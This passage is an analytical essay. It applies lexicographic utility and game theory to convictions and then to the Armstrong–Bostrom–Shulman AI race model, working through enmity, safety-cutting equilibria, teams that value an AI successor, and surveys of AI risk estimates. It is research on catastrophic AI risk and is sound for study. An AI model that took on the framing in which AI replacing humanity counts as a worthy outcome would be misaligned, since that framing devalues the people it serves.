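Much of game theory doesn't use continuity. Suppose that two churches each rank the outcomes of a religious dispute in this order, from best to worst: our faith rules alone, both faiths are free, the two sides fight, the other faith rules alone. This is the ranking in the prisoner's dilemma, and each church does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The argument depends only on the order of the outcomes, and neither church has to compare a gamble with a certainty, so it would still hold if each church put its faith infinitely far above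 its members' lives.

The sovereign's penalty deters an attack only if the loss outweighs the gain. If the attacker would lose money but gain something for the faith, and faith has lexical priority over money, no fine is large enough. A modeller can still include the fine, but has to record it separately from the gain.

The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out how to do this in 1954. In his theory, called lexicographic expected utility, each outcome has a list of payoffs in order of importance. A person compares two gambles by the expected value of the first payoff, and considers the second only if those expected values are exactly equal. The theory keeps all the usual axioms except continuity. The believer's outcomes become (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the faith and life columns of the table above.

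Such lists cannot be used as freely as ordinary payoffs, even in the simplest games. Fishburn shows this in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* (1971). Game theorists had thought otherwise for some years, and he admits that he had too. His first example is abstract, but a siege can illustrate it. A congregation inside a town can bring in scripture by the north gate or bread by the south gate, and one guard can watch only one gate. The congregation gives scripture lexical priority over bread, and the guard's preferences are the exact reverse of the congregation's. The first number in each cell is for scripture and the second is for bread.

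| | Guard watches south | Guard watches north |
|---|---|---|
| **Bring scripture by the north gate** | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Bring bread by the south gate** | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both sides can choose at random. If there is any chance that the north gate is open, the congregation will always try for scripture, so the guard will always watch the north gate. The congregation then has no chance of getting scripture and will always go for bread, so the guard will move to the south gate. That opens the north gate, and the cycle starts again. No pair of strategies, random or otherwise, is an equilibrium.

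With ordinary payoffs, the game would have an equilibrium. If scripture is worth 1,000 and bread 1, the congregation tries for scripture once in 1,001 attempts, the guard leaves the north gate open equally rarely, and neither can gain by changing. Lexical priority also leaves the congregation without a safest plan. As long as it sometimes tries for scripture, a guard who knows its habits will stay at the north gate, so the less often it tries, the more bread it gets. But if it never tries, the guard moves south and the congregation gets nothing. The safest plan would therefore be to try for scripture with the smallest probability above zero, but no such probability exists.

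Fishburn proves that some of the standard theory still holds. When a game like this, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has an equilibrium, each side's equilibrium strategy gives it the best result it can guarantee, and all equilibria are equally good. But other games have no equilibrium even though both sides have a safest strategy. He concludes that game theory without continuity is "rather barren".

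That verdict is fair for games in which the players must be unpredictable, as the congregation and the guard must. It doesn't apply to the two churches, because each has a best move whatever the other does. A modeller loses the guarantee that every finite game has an equilibrium, but many games still have one.

Later work has found more use for lexicographic methods, but applies them to beliefs rather than values. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) keep a single ordinary scale of value and rank beliefs in levels. Someone might think that a die could land on an edge, but that this is infinitely less likely than landing on a face. If one bet pays her v dollars when the die shows a 1, and another pays one dollar when it shows a 2 or lands on an edge, she prefers the first bet when v is above 1 and the second otherwise, so no value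 of v makes her indifferent. Their sequel, also from 1991, uses such beliefs to single out the more credible equilibria in a game. This helps to model a player who won't quite rule out an opponent's mistake, but not a martyr, who ranks values in levels.

Blume and colleagues point out that a single payoff per outcome can replace a list if payoffs may include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. *When No Price Is Right* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2022) also uses such numbers to represent preferences that violate continuity. If faith is worth 1 and life is worth an infinitesimal ε, the believer's outcomes are worth 1 + ε, 1 and ε, and B is worth the same as the gamble when p = 1 − ε. Even the siege has an equilibrium again if each side can take its less likely option with probability ε/(1 + ε), though no die could produce that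 probability.

Payoffs can represent a conviction with lexical priority if the modeller uses lists or infinitesimals. Lloyd is right that ordinary numbers can't do this when gambles are involved.

### Tiny risks and forbidden acts

The more serious problem with strict lexical priority is that tiny probabilities decide everything. Suppose the believer can flee abroad and almost certainly live in peace, but her chance of someday losing her faith would be one in a billion higher than if she stayed and died. Under lexical priority, she should stay and die. Nearly everything she does makes some tiny difference to her chance of keeping her faith, so she should also choose her dinner, her friends and her route to church by that difference alone. Her own comfort would matter only in the rare case of an exact tie, but real martyrs don't seem to have lived this way.

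One reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a version of this view in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They call a theory *reckless* if it recommends giving up something certain, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormously better. A *timid* theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They argue that a theory that is neither reckless nor timid must reject transitivity. Adding a threshold to strict lexical priority makes it timid instead of reckless.

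The risks a threshold permits also depend on how you divide a life into choices. Suppose the believer ignores any risk to her faith below one in ten thousand, and her job exposes her to a risk of one in twenty thousand each day. She can ignore that risk every day, but over thirty years her chance of losing her faith is about 42 per cent, which she would never have accepted if she had faced the thirty years as a single choice.

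Another compromise is to accept continuity for everyday choices and reject it only when a catastrophe is possible. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this won't work for someone who wants as much as possible of a value that varies continuously, such as lifetime income. Given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, accepting continuity for everyday choices commits her to accepting it for catastrophic ones. The argument may not apply to a martyr, because she either denies her God or doesn't, but it is a problem for anyone whose highest value comes in degrees.

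The believer may be following a duty that she herself must not deny Christ, whatever happens as a result, rather than ranking outcomes. Suppose two of her friends will deny Christ unless the king leaves them alone, and he will do so if she denies Christ once. She would do it if she wanted as few denials as possible, but she will refuse if her duty constrains her own acts. Venezia, borrowing from Raz, describes the reasons that Lloyd finds in transcendent interests as "absolute", meaning that they always outweigh other reasons. A constraint instead rules out some acts before any reasons are weighed.

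Game theorists can represent a constraint without changing the payoffs, by deleting the forbidden act from the player's list of strategies. If the believer can't renounce her faith, the king no longer has a reason to threaten her, and he has to decide whether to kill her or leave her alone. She can weigh everything else with ordinary numbers, so an equilibrium is again guaranteed. A duty of this sort is easier to model than a lexical ranking, provided that the modeller knows about it, although Eggers worried that unconditional duties would make game theory misleading for Hobbes's people.

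Risk also makes absolute duties hard to apply. A believer who must never deny Christ has to decide whether she may travel through a country where there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she will deny him under torture. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) proposes a rule for absolute duties called "filtered maximization" and requires, among other things, that it separate acceptable from unacceptable risks of breaking a duty. Some such line seems unavoidable, and it brings back the problem of small risks that add up. A believer with several absolute duties may also find that together they forbid every option she has, so she will need to know which duty comes first.

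### Can any behaviour be given a payoff?

These methods give the modeller a lot of freedom. He can write that a believer's faith was worth 1,000 to her if she goes to the stake, or 0.5 if she renounces it. If the numbers don't fit, he can add a second level of value or delete a strategy. Critics say that a theory that can fit any behaviour predicts none. The axioms do rule out some patterns of choice, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, which violates transitivity. But a believer's single choice between renouncing her faith and being executed can't form such a pattern.

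The usual reply is that the modeller must fix the payoffs before observing the behaviour he wants to explain, which he could do using the believer's earlier choices. Suppose she went to a forbidden service when one worshipper in ten was caught and killed, and that she would have regarded staying at home as abandoning her faith. If her life was worth 1 to her and her faith was worth w, going was worth w + 0.9 and staying at home was worth 1, so w was at least 0.1. This is very weak evidence that she would accept certain death. Now suppose that she stayed at home when the risk rose to one in two. Then w + 0.5 was less than 1, so w was less than 0.5. The modeller has to predict that she will give in when the king threatens her with certain death, and his prediction is wrong if she goes to the stake instead.

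The modeller may protest that the prisoner's faith had grown stronger in the meantime. That may well be true, since persecution sometimes strengthens conviction, but it supports his theory only if he said beforehand what would strengthen her faith and by roughly how much. A model that counts only survival and gain has an advantage here because it needs no information about prisoners' beliefs to predict that they will all recant. In some persecutions that prediction is right about most prisoners, though it is always wrong about the martyrs. A modeller who thinks conviction explains the martyrs should be able to say before the trial which prisoners will refuse to recant.

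## Convictions inside a model of the AI race

The best-known model of the AI race, presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), includes a parameter called *enmity* for how much a team hates to lose. The paper first appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several later models build on it. The paper restricts enmity to a range that excludes the strongest convictions, but the mathematics still works outside that range.

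### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

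Suppose one team has capability 0.8 and chooses safety 0.5, while its rival has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.2. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the weaker and more careless team wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who builds a safe AI. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

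You can measure enmity with a gamble, as decision theorists do for any payoff. Suppose a team with enmity e can either let its rival win safely, which is worth 1 − e, or seize the win itself at a risk r of disaster, which is worth 1 − r. It takes the gamble whenever r is less than e. So enmity, up to 1, is the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win in place of a safe rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found it unacceptable to lag behind. An official who would accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster to prevent a rival's safe win has an enmity of at least 0.1.

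Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory (an enmity above 1), but treat them as "beyond the scope of the current paper". Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also keep enmity below 1, because the leaders of two rival states might each prefer the other's global dominance to nuclear annihilation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls it unrealistic even to treat a rival's victory and a disaster as equally bad, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

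That is probably right about most states, but it excludes the people Lloyd writes about. If a disaster would kill everyone, a team with an enmity above 1 would rather die than see its rival win, as in the Cold War slogan "better dead than red". Its interest in stopping the rival is then transcendent in Lloyd's sense.

When e is above 1, the rival's safe win is the worst outcome, and disaster falls between it and the team's own safe win. A team with e = 2 is indifferent between certain disaster and a coin toss between its own safe win and its rival's. A team with e = 10 would choose certain disaster over a gamble between those two wins unless its own chance of winning was above 90 per cent. These payoffs are still finite, so continuity holds. Only a team that preferred disaster to any chance of a rival's victory, however small, would need an infinite e.

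### How enmity makes teams careless

Take two teams with the same enmity, and suppose that each knows its own capability but not the other's. Every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in which both teams follow the same rule for turning capability into safety, and for this case their formula gives

s = c / (1 + e)

To see why, suppose you and your rival both follow this rule. You will then beat every weaker rival, so your chance of winning is c. Now suppose you cut your safety by a tiny amount ε.

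1. Your AI becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if you win, so the cut costs you εc.
2. Your score rises by ε. The rule gives a rival of capability x a score of xe/(1 + e), so you now also beat rivals who are slightly stronger than you, and your chance of winning rises by ε(1 + e)/e.
3. Each of those extra wins replaces a rival's AI about as safe as yours, worth (1 − e)s to you, with your own, worth s. You gain es.
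4. The total gain is ε(1 + e)/e × es, or ε(1 + e)s. It equals the cost when s = c/(1 + e), so at that point you have no reason to change your safety in either direction.

The more capable of the two teams wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so the chance of disaster is 1 − (2/3)/(1 + e).

| Enmity | Safety chosen by a team with capability 0.6 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 56% |
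| 1 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 94% |

The last two rows go beyond what Armstrong and colleagues worked out, but nothing in the four steps requires e to be below 1.

The chance of disaster rises only slightly as enmity passes 1, from 65 per cent at e = 0.9 to 68 per cent at e = 1.1. Lloyd's boundary is decisive for a king who threatens people with death, but in this race a team that would just barely prefer death to defeat behaves almost exactly like one that would just barely prefer defeat. The risk depends on how strongly the team feels, so a secular government with an enmity of 0.9 is nearly as dangerous as a mildly fanatical one.

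High enmity can also come from something other than a creed. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) distinguish two sources. States may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would endanger any state's security. They suggest that the United States ignored some safety concerns about the atomic bomb because it feared a German victory, and that it would presumably have taken fewer risks in a race against Britain. An observer who knows that a government's enmity is 0.9 therefore knows what it would risk to win, but not whether it is acting on ideology or fear.

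In Stafford and colleagues' model, enmity can only raise the danger, whatever its source, because, they write, "Enmity is the reason to cut corners". Most of the other quantities in the model can raise or lower the danger, depending on the rest.

### More rivals and more information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can raise or lower the risk of disaster. With e = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, their formula for teams that know only their own capability gives a 56 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 72 per cent with five. The effect reverses when capability matters much more than corner-cutting. If capabilities range from 0 to 6, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

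Their most surprising finding is that information can be dangerous. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster for two teams in two versions of the race, worked out from their formulas:

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
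| **Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has a good chance of winning without skimping on safety, so it has more to lose by making its AI dangerous. In the second row, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge because two teams that discover they are closely matched will both abandon most of their precautions.

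Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this last result depends on an assumption about luck. In the original model, the highest score always wins, even if it is only a hair's breadth ahead. They instead let a team with score k₁ beat a team with score k₂ with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins about 62 per cent of the time if m = 5 and over 99 per cent of the time if m = 50. The original model corresponds to an infinite m. In the example they plot, public information is the more dangerous kind only when m is above 6. Below that, a small lead guarantees so little that even closely matched teams have less reason to cut corners, while teams that can see they are far apart compete less.

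Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their historical example of dangerous secrecy. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and American planners, who couldn't check, believed they were behind and hurried. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. They find that these races are more dangerous because each team bears less of the harm from its own risks.

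For very hostile teams, though, disaster is less likely in this model when capabilities are public, a result that neither paper mentions. When both capabilities are known and enmity (e) is 1, the weaker team already takes no precautions, and the stronger team takes as much care as its lead allows. More enmity can't make the weaker team any faster, so with capabilities from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster stays at 67 per cent for every enmity from 1 upwards. For teams that know only their own capability, it rises towards 100 per cent.

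### Racing for the sake of safety

A team without enmity may still race. Even if it wants only to prevent a disaster and doesn't care who wins, it may cut corners on safety if it thinks its rival is careless. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyze this case, but it can be worked out from the rules of their model.

Suppose neither of two teams knows any capabilities, which again range from 0 to 1, and your rival has fixed its safety at 0.2. Your enmity is 0, so your payoff is simply the chance that the winner's AI is safe. If you choose complete safety, you win only 2 per cent of the time, and the overall chance of a safe AI is 0.216. If you choose s = 0.2, you win half the time, but your AI is as dangerous as your rival's, so the chance is 0.2. Between these extremes, with s = 0.2 + d, you win with probability (1 − d)²/2, and the chance of a safe AI is

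0.2 + d(1 − d)²/2

This is highest at d = 1/3. You do best at s = 0.53, where you win about 22 per cent of the time and the chance of a safe AI is 0.274.

In this case, someone who cares only about safety should give up nearly half of it, though doing so lowers the chance of disaster only slightly, from 78 per cent to 73 per cent. Anthropic has given broadly similar reasons for competing. Stafford and colleagues likewise note that a state may deploy a risky technology to pre-empt a rival's recklessness as well as to win.

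The motive is also hard to detect from the outside. Against the same careless rival, a team with e = 1 would choose a safety level of 0.40, and a team with e = 2 would choose 0.27. An observer who saw a team choose 0.5 might mistake it for a slightly cautious enemy of its rival when it was trying to save everyone.

The difference appears when the rival changes its safety level. In this version of the race, a team with no enmity always wants its safety level to be one third of a point above its rival's, up to complete safety at 1. If the rival rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the team rises from 0.53 to 0.83, and two such teams that keep responding to each other both reach 1. A pure safety motive leads to racing only when the other side is careless or seems to be.

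Even this escape is fragile when capabilities are secret. In the earlier case, where each team knows only its own capability, complete safety on both sides is an equilibrium if enmity is exactly zero, but with an enmity of 0.001 the chance of disaster is still 33 per cent. A team with almost no capability has almost no chance of winning, so it loses almost nothing by dropping its precautions. Slightly stronger teams then have a reason to stay ahead of it, because its AI would be worse than theirs, and the same reasoning applies up to the strongest team. Each team reduces its precautions mainly to keep less careful teams from winning.

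Fear of disaster thus restrains competitors only if holding back makes disaster less likely. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), waiting doesn't change the chance of a global catastrophe, so a player will deploy its AI at the same point however severe the catastrophe would be. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting usually means surviving, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Other models give more hopeful results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which a low shared risk sustains perpetual racing between two firms, while a high one rules it out.

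### When disaster has a positive value

So far, every team has given disaster a payoff of 0 and its own safe win a payoff of 1. But some people might see some good in what the model counts as a disaster, for instance because they believe AI would be a worthy successor species. Suppose both teams give disaster a value of v, between 0 and 1, and the other payoffs stay the same.

Extra safety now gains a team less. If it wins, each additional point of safety replaces an outcome worth v with one worth 1, a gain of 1 − v. As v approaches 1, that gain disappears, but precautions still cost the team as much speed as before. The effect is the same as raising enmity from e to

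e / (1 − v)

because what matters is how bad a rival's win is *compared with* a disaster. For two teams that know only their own capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5, the results are as follows. None of them is in the original paper.

| Value given to disaster | Equivalent enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99% |

These teams need not hate each other more than the teams in the first row do. They only moderately prefer winning, but no other concern holds them back. You couldn't tell from behavior in the race alone whether a team loathes its rival or is untroubled by the end of humanity. The difference would matter to anyone trying to change the teams' minds, because making peace between them would help with a team that loathes its rival much more directly than arguing about the value of human survival.

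In the other direction, the same arithmetic turns a conviction that catastrophe is overwhelmingly bad into a very low enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on whether states might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, gives a safe win a payoff of 1, a rival's safe win 1 − W and a disaster −C. It allows C to be greater than 1, so that a disaster can be much worse than losing, and presents this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. But the zero point and the unit of a payoff scale are arbitrary, and on Armstrong and colleagues' scale these payoffs amount to an enmity of W/(1 + C). If W = 1 and C = 9, enmity is 0.1, so the original model already covers a team that regards disaster as ten times as great a loss as a rival's victory.

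### Deadlock, and races that tempt nobody

Convictions can also change what kind of game the race is. The table shows how one developer ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The rival is assumed to rank them the same way.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock | No temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival takes care | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both take care | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
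| It takes care while the rival races | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first column is the game from Hobbes's war. A sovereign can solve it by imposing a penalty of more than 1 on racing, which leaves both developers better off.

In *Deadlock*, only the middle two outcomes change places, so both developers get 3 if they both race and 2 if they both take care. A developer who thinks delay is itself a wrong might rank the outcomes this way. Racing is still the better choice whatever the other does, so an observer sees the same behaviour. A sovereign could still stop the race with a penalty of more than 2, but each developer would be worse off by its own ranking. Neither has any reason to sign a treaty or set up an inspectorate, or to obey one except to avoid the penalty. Hobbes argued for a sovereign on the grounds that everyone has something to gain from one, but here the competitors have nothing to gain.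 Other people may gain a great deal, and an existing government could restrain the developers for the public's sake.

Arguments for AI treaties usually assume that nobody prefers a race to coordinated restraint. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), for example, all states prefer coordinated restraint to a race with uncertain winners and certain risks. But a conviction could lead some states to prefer the race.

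Deadlock between two evenly matched teams begins at an enmity (e) of 2, twice the level at which interests become transcendent. In a restatement of the original model, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the payoff a team can expect before it knows how capable it is. For two teams, this is the expected safety of the winner multiplied by 1 − e/2. When e is below 2, both teams gain from anything that makes the winner safer, so they would welcome an enforced agreement. When e is above 2, the payoff from even a perfectly safe race is negative, and both would prefer certain disaster. A team with an enmity of 1.5 would rather die than lose, but it would still accept a safe race with an even chance of winning.

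A team with probability p of winning the safe race will prefer disaster to that race once its enmity exceeds 1/(1 − p), so the threshold rises with its chance of winning. The threshold is 10 for a team with a 90 per cent chance and about 1.33 for a team with a 25 per cent chance. As enmity rises, an agreement that froze the existing order would therefore lose the underdog's support long before the leader's.

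The last column of the ranking table shows the opposite case, in which taking care is better whatever the rival does, so nobody needs a sovereign. A developer might rank the outcomes this way if it feared disaster far more than defeat and thought that joining a race would only add to the danger. But if it believed that a careless rival would be even more dangerous unopposed, it would rank a mutual race above taking care alone, and that swap would produce an assurance game.

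Roussel and colleagues find both of these games in their model. Each of two states either pauses or races with a 15 per cent risk of disaster. They call the result *Safe Harmony* when both would pause regardless, *Trust* when each would pause only if the other did, and *Preemption* when the only stable outcome is a race. In a fourth world, *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races. For evenly matched states with a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in their notation), their formulas give these boundaries:

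| Cost of disaster, C | Equivalent enmity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Above 0.39 | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.10 to 0.39 | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Below 0.10 | Safe Harmony |

In this example, a state will pause without any assurance about its rival only if it considers disaster at least about ten times as great a loss as defeat. Deadlock doesn't appear in the table of worlds because, when the two sides are evenly matched, a state that never prefers disaster to defeat will always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race.

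### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues' model keeps enmity fixed during the race, though they suggest that rivals can reduce it beforehand by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that the race itself makes teams hate each other more. If two teams begin with an enmity of 0.5 and each takes the other's corner-cutting as proof of bad character, their enmity might reach 1 before either finishes, and the chance of disaster would rise from 56 to 67 per cent.

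Teams also choose only once in the original model, so they can't react to falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a repeated race in pairs. Unsafe development paid more and moved players 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it increased their own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants were no more careful at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when behind.

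These patterns come from exploratory analyses done after the planned tests had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only some versions. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too. Still, many players raced even though none of them was defending a faith or a civilization. Ordinary rivalry may be enough to explain why an AI company would cut corners after a competitor's launch.

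The model also assumes that all teams have the same motives. The paper mentions different levels of enmity as a possible refinement, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do something similar by letting states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. They assume that democracies consider it worse than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. One side's indifference to disaster can therefore make both sides more reckless, even if the other side's values haven't changed. Giving both teams the average of their motives would hide this effect.

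The model also gives each organization one set of payoffs, as if it were a person. Roussel and colleagues admit the same limitation in their own model, and point out that a government is also playing games at home, such as trying to win the next election. An AI company may have a founder who wants to save humanity, investors who want a return and engineers who want to build something astonishing, so it isn't obvious whose enmity the model should count.

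A company may not have consistent preferences even if each of its directors does. Suppose that three directors vote on whether their company should pause, race or merge with a rival. From best to worst, the first ranks the options pause, race, merge; the second ranks them race, merge, pause; and the third ranks them merge, pause, race. By two votes to one, the board prefers pausing to racing, racing to merging, and merging to pausing. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, so no payoffs can represent them, and what the company does will depend on who sets the agenda.

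## Separating convictions from beliefs and from self-interest

A developer may race because it values the prize unusually highly, because it thinks the danger is small, or because racing is profitable. In the race model, all three motives can lead to the same low level of safety. Anyone who wants to slow the developer down needs to know which motive is at work, because evidence can correct a misjudgment of the danger, but a developer racing for profit needs a financial deterrent such as a fine.

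### Four developers and one inequality

Suppose a developer can accelerate or hold back, and holding back leaves the world as it is. Accelerating brings disaster with probability p and success otherwise. The developer accelerates if

(1 − p) × gain > p × loss

The table sets the gain from success at 1 and compares four developers. The profiteer agrees with the cautious developer about the risk and the loss, but he also gets a private reward worth 2 for accelerating, whatever happens afterwards.

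| | Chance of disaster, p | Loss | Expected gain | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimist** | 2% | 10 | 0.98 | 0.2 | Accelerates |
| **Cautious developer** | 20% | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | Holds back |
| **Enthusiast** | 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Accelerates |
| **Profiteer** | 20% | 10 | 0.8 + 2 | 2 | Accelerates |

Without a private reward, a developer accelerates whenever p is below gain ÷ (gain + loss). That limit is about 9 per cent for a loss of 10 and 50 per cent for a loss of 1. A study that convinced the optimist that the risk was 20 per cent would therefore stop him. The enthusiast already accepts the 20 per cent figure, and no estimate below 50 per cent will change his decision. At his current estimate, he would stop only if persuaded that disaster is more than four times as bad as success is good. The profiteer would stop if he faced a fine worth more than 0.8 to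 him.

In theory, a fine would also stop the optimist and the enthusiast, since their margins are only 0.78 and 0.6. But the enthusiast's margin is a good that he expects for the world, and a fine counts against it only as far as he cares about money. The profiteer wants money, so a fine takes away what tempts him.

The enthusiast isn't yet one of Lloyd's zealots, because he would stop if the risk of disaster were 50 per cent. If a disaster would kill him, he is accepting a 20 per cent risk of death for something he values, as fishermen do at a lower risk. But suppose a developer would rather die and have AI exist than live without it. If the disaster leaves behind the AI he wanted, his loss is zero or less, so he accelerates at any probability of disaster short of certainty.

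People in the AI debate disagree about which of these developers they are facing. In *Winning the power to lose*, Katja Grace (2025) argued that AI risk puts most people on the same side, because everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. Adam Kaufman replied in the comments that some people would happily take a 50 per cent chance of death for a 50 per cent chance of a superintelligence that shares human aims, while others wouldn't risk a 10 per cent chance of extinction for a 90 per cent chance of utopia. By the inequality, the first group thinks the loss is no bigger than the gain, and the second thinks it is more than nine times as big. Matthew Barnett, who puts himself on the accelerationist side, said that his disagreements with others often come down to values, such as how bad it would be to delay medicines that could have saved people's ageing parents. Another commenter,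 Knight Lee, thought the dispute was mostly factual. He said accelerationists tend to think the risk is low, and those who see the danger and race anyway expect something worse if another country wins.

People with identical forecasts can want different policies because they value different things, as Logan Riggs's arithmetic in the same discussion shows. About 1 per cent of the world's people die each year. If very powerful AI would end those deaths, a year's delay would mean losing 1 per cent of everyone alive, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. This counts all living people equally. Riggs estimated that someone who cares mostly about her young children, who will very probably survive the year anyway, should accept the delay for a reduction of a tenth of a point. Michael Dickens added that the calculation leaves out people who aren't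 born yet, and counting them lowers the required reduction further.

### How far the estimates differ

AI researchers disagree so much about p, the probability of disaster, that they could clash over how fast to develop AI even if they all had the same values. The research group AI Impacts published its latest survey of them in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers said at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent said at least 25 per cent. If they all thought disaster was ten times as bad as success is good, roughly half would accelerate and half would hold back. If they all thought it was three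 times as bad, those who put p below 25 per cent would accelerate, which is about three quarters of them.

The median has doubled since the 2023 round, which AI Impacts published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The wording of the risk question seems to matter little. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents get one of three versions at random, and in 2023 each version had a median of 5 or 10 per cent. Answers about timing, however, depend a great deal on wording. Portfolio reports that the researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not see an even chance of every occupation being automated until 2098.

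Only a tenth of the researchers invited took part, and the survey probably underrepresents those at the leading AI companies, who publish less in the venues where AI Impacts looked for names. It is hard to know how much this skews the results, but who takes part can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of the risk of about 50 per cent beforehand.

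Evidence of what the people who run or publicly criticize AI companies believe comes mostly from quotations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (10 to 25 per cent), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20 per cent), Dan Hendrycks (over 80 per cent) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9 per cent). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Yann LeCun's estimate at zero. The two papers differ on Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10 to 20 per cent in the first and about 50 per cent in the second. In 2026 he called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Many such figures have no time frame, and some people mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of power.

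The p in the inequality is the risk that a developer *adds* by accelerating, and none of these figures measures quite that. A company head who puts the total risk at 20 per cent and builds anyway may be an enthusiast, or may think that nearly all of that risk would remain if her company stopped. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring p. The median expert estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The gap of about 8 points is just under the optimist's limit of 9, so a slightly different view of the loss would reverse the decision. But this gap is the effect of the whole field moving faster, and one company's share of it could be much smaller.

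Some of the disagreement is about when harm might occur. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI sceptics and 11 people worried about AI, who disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' median estimates for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years were 30 and 40 per cent. Evidence about how fast AI is improving might narrow this kind of disagreement, but a debate about the value of humanity probably wouldn't.

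### Disagreement as an insult

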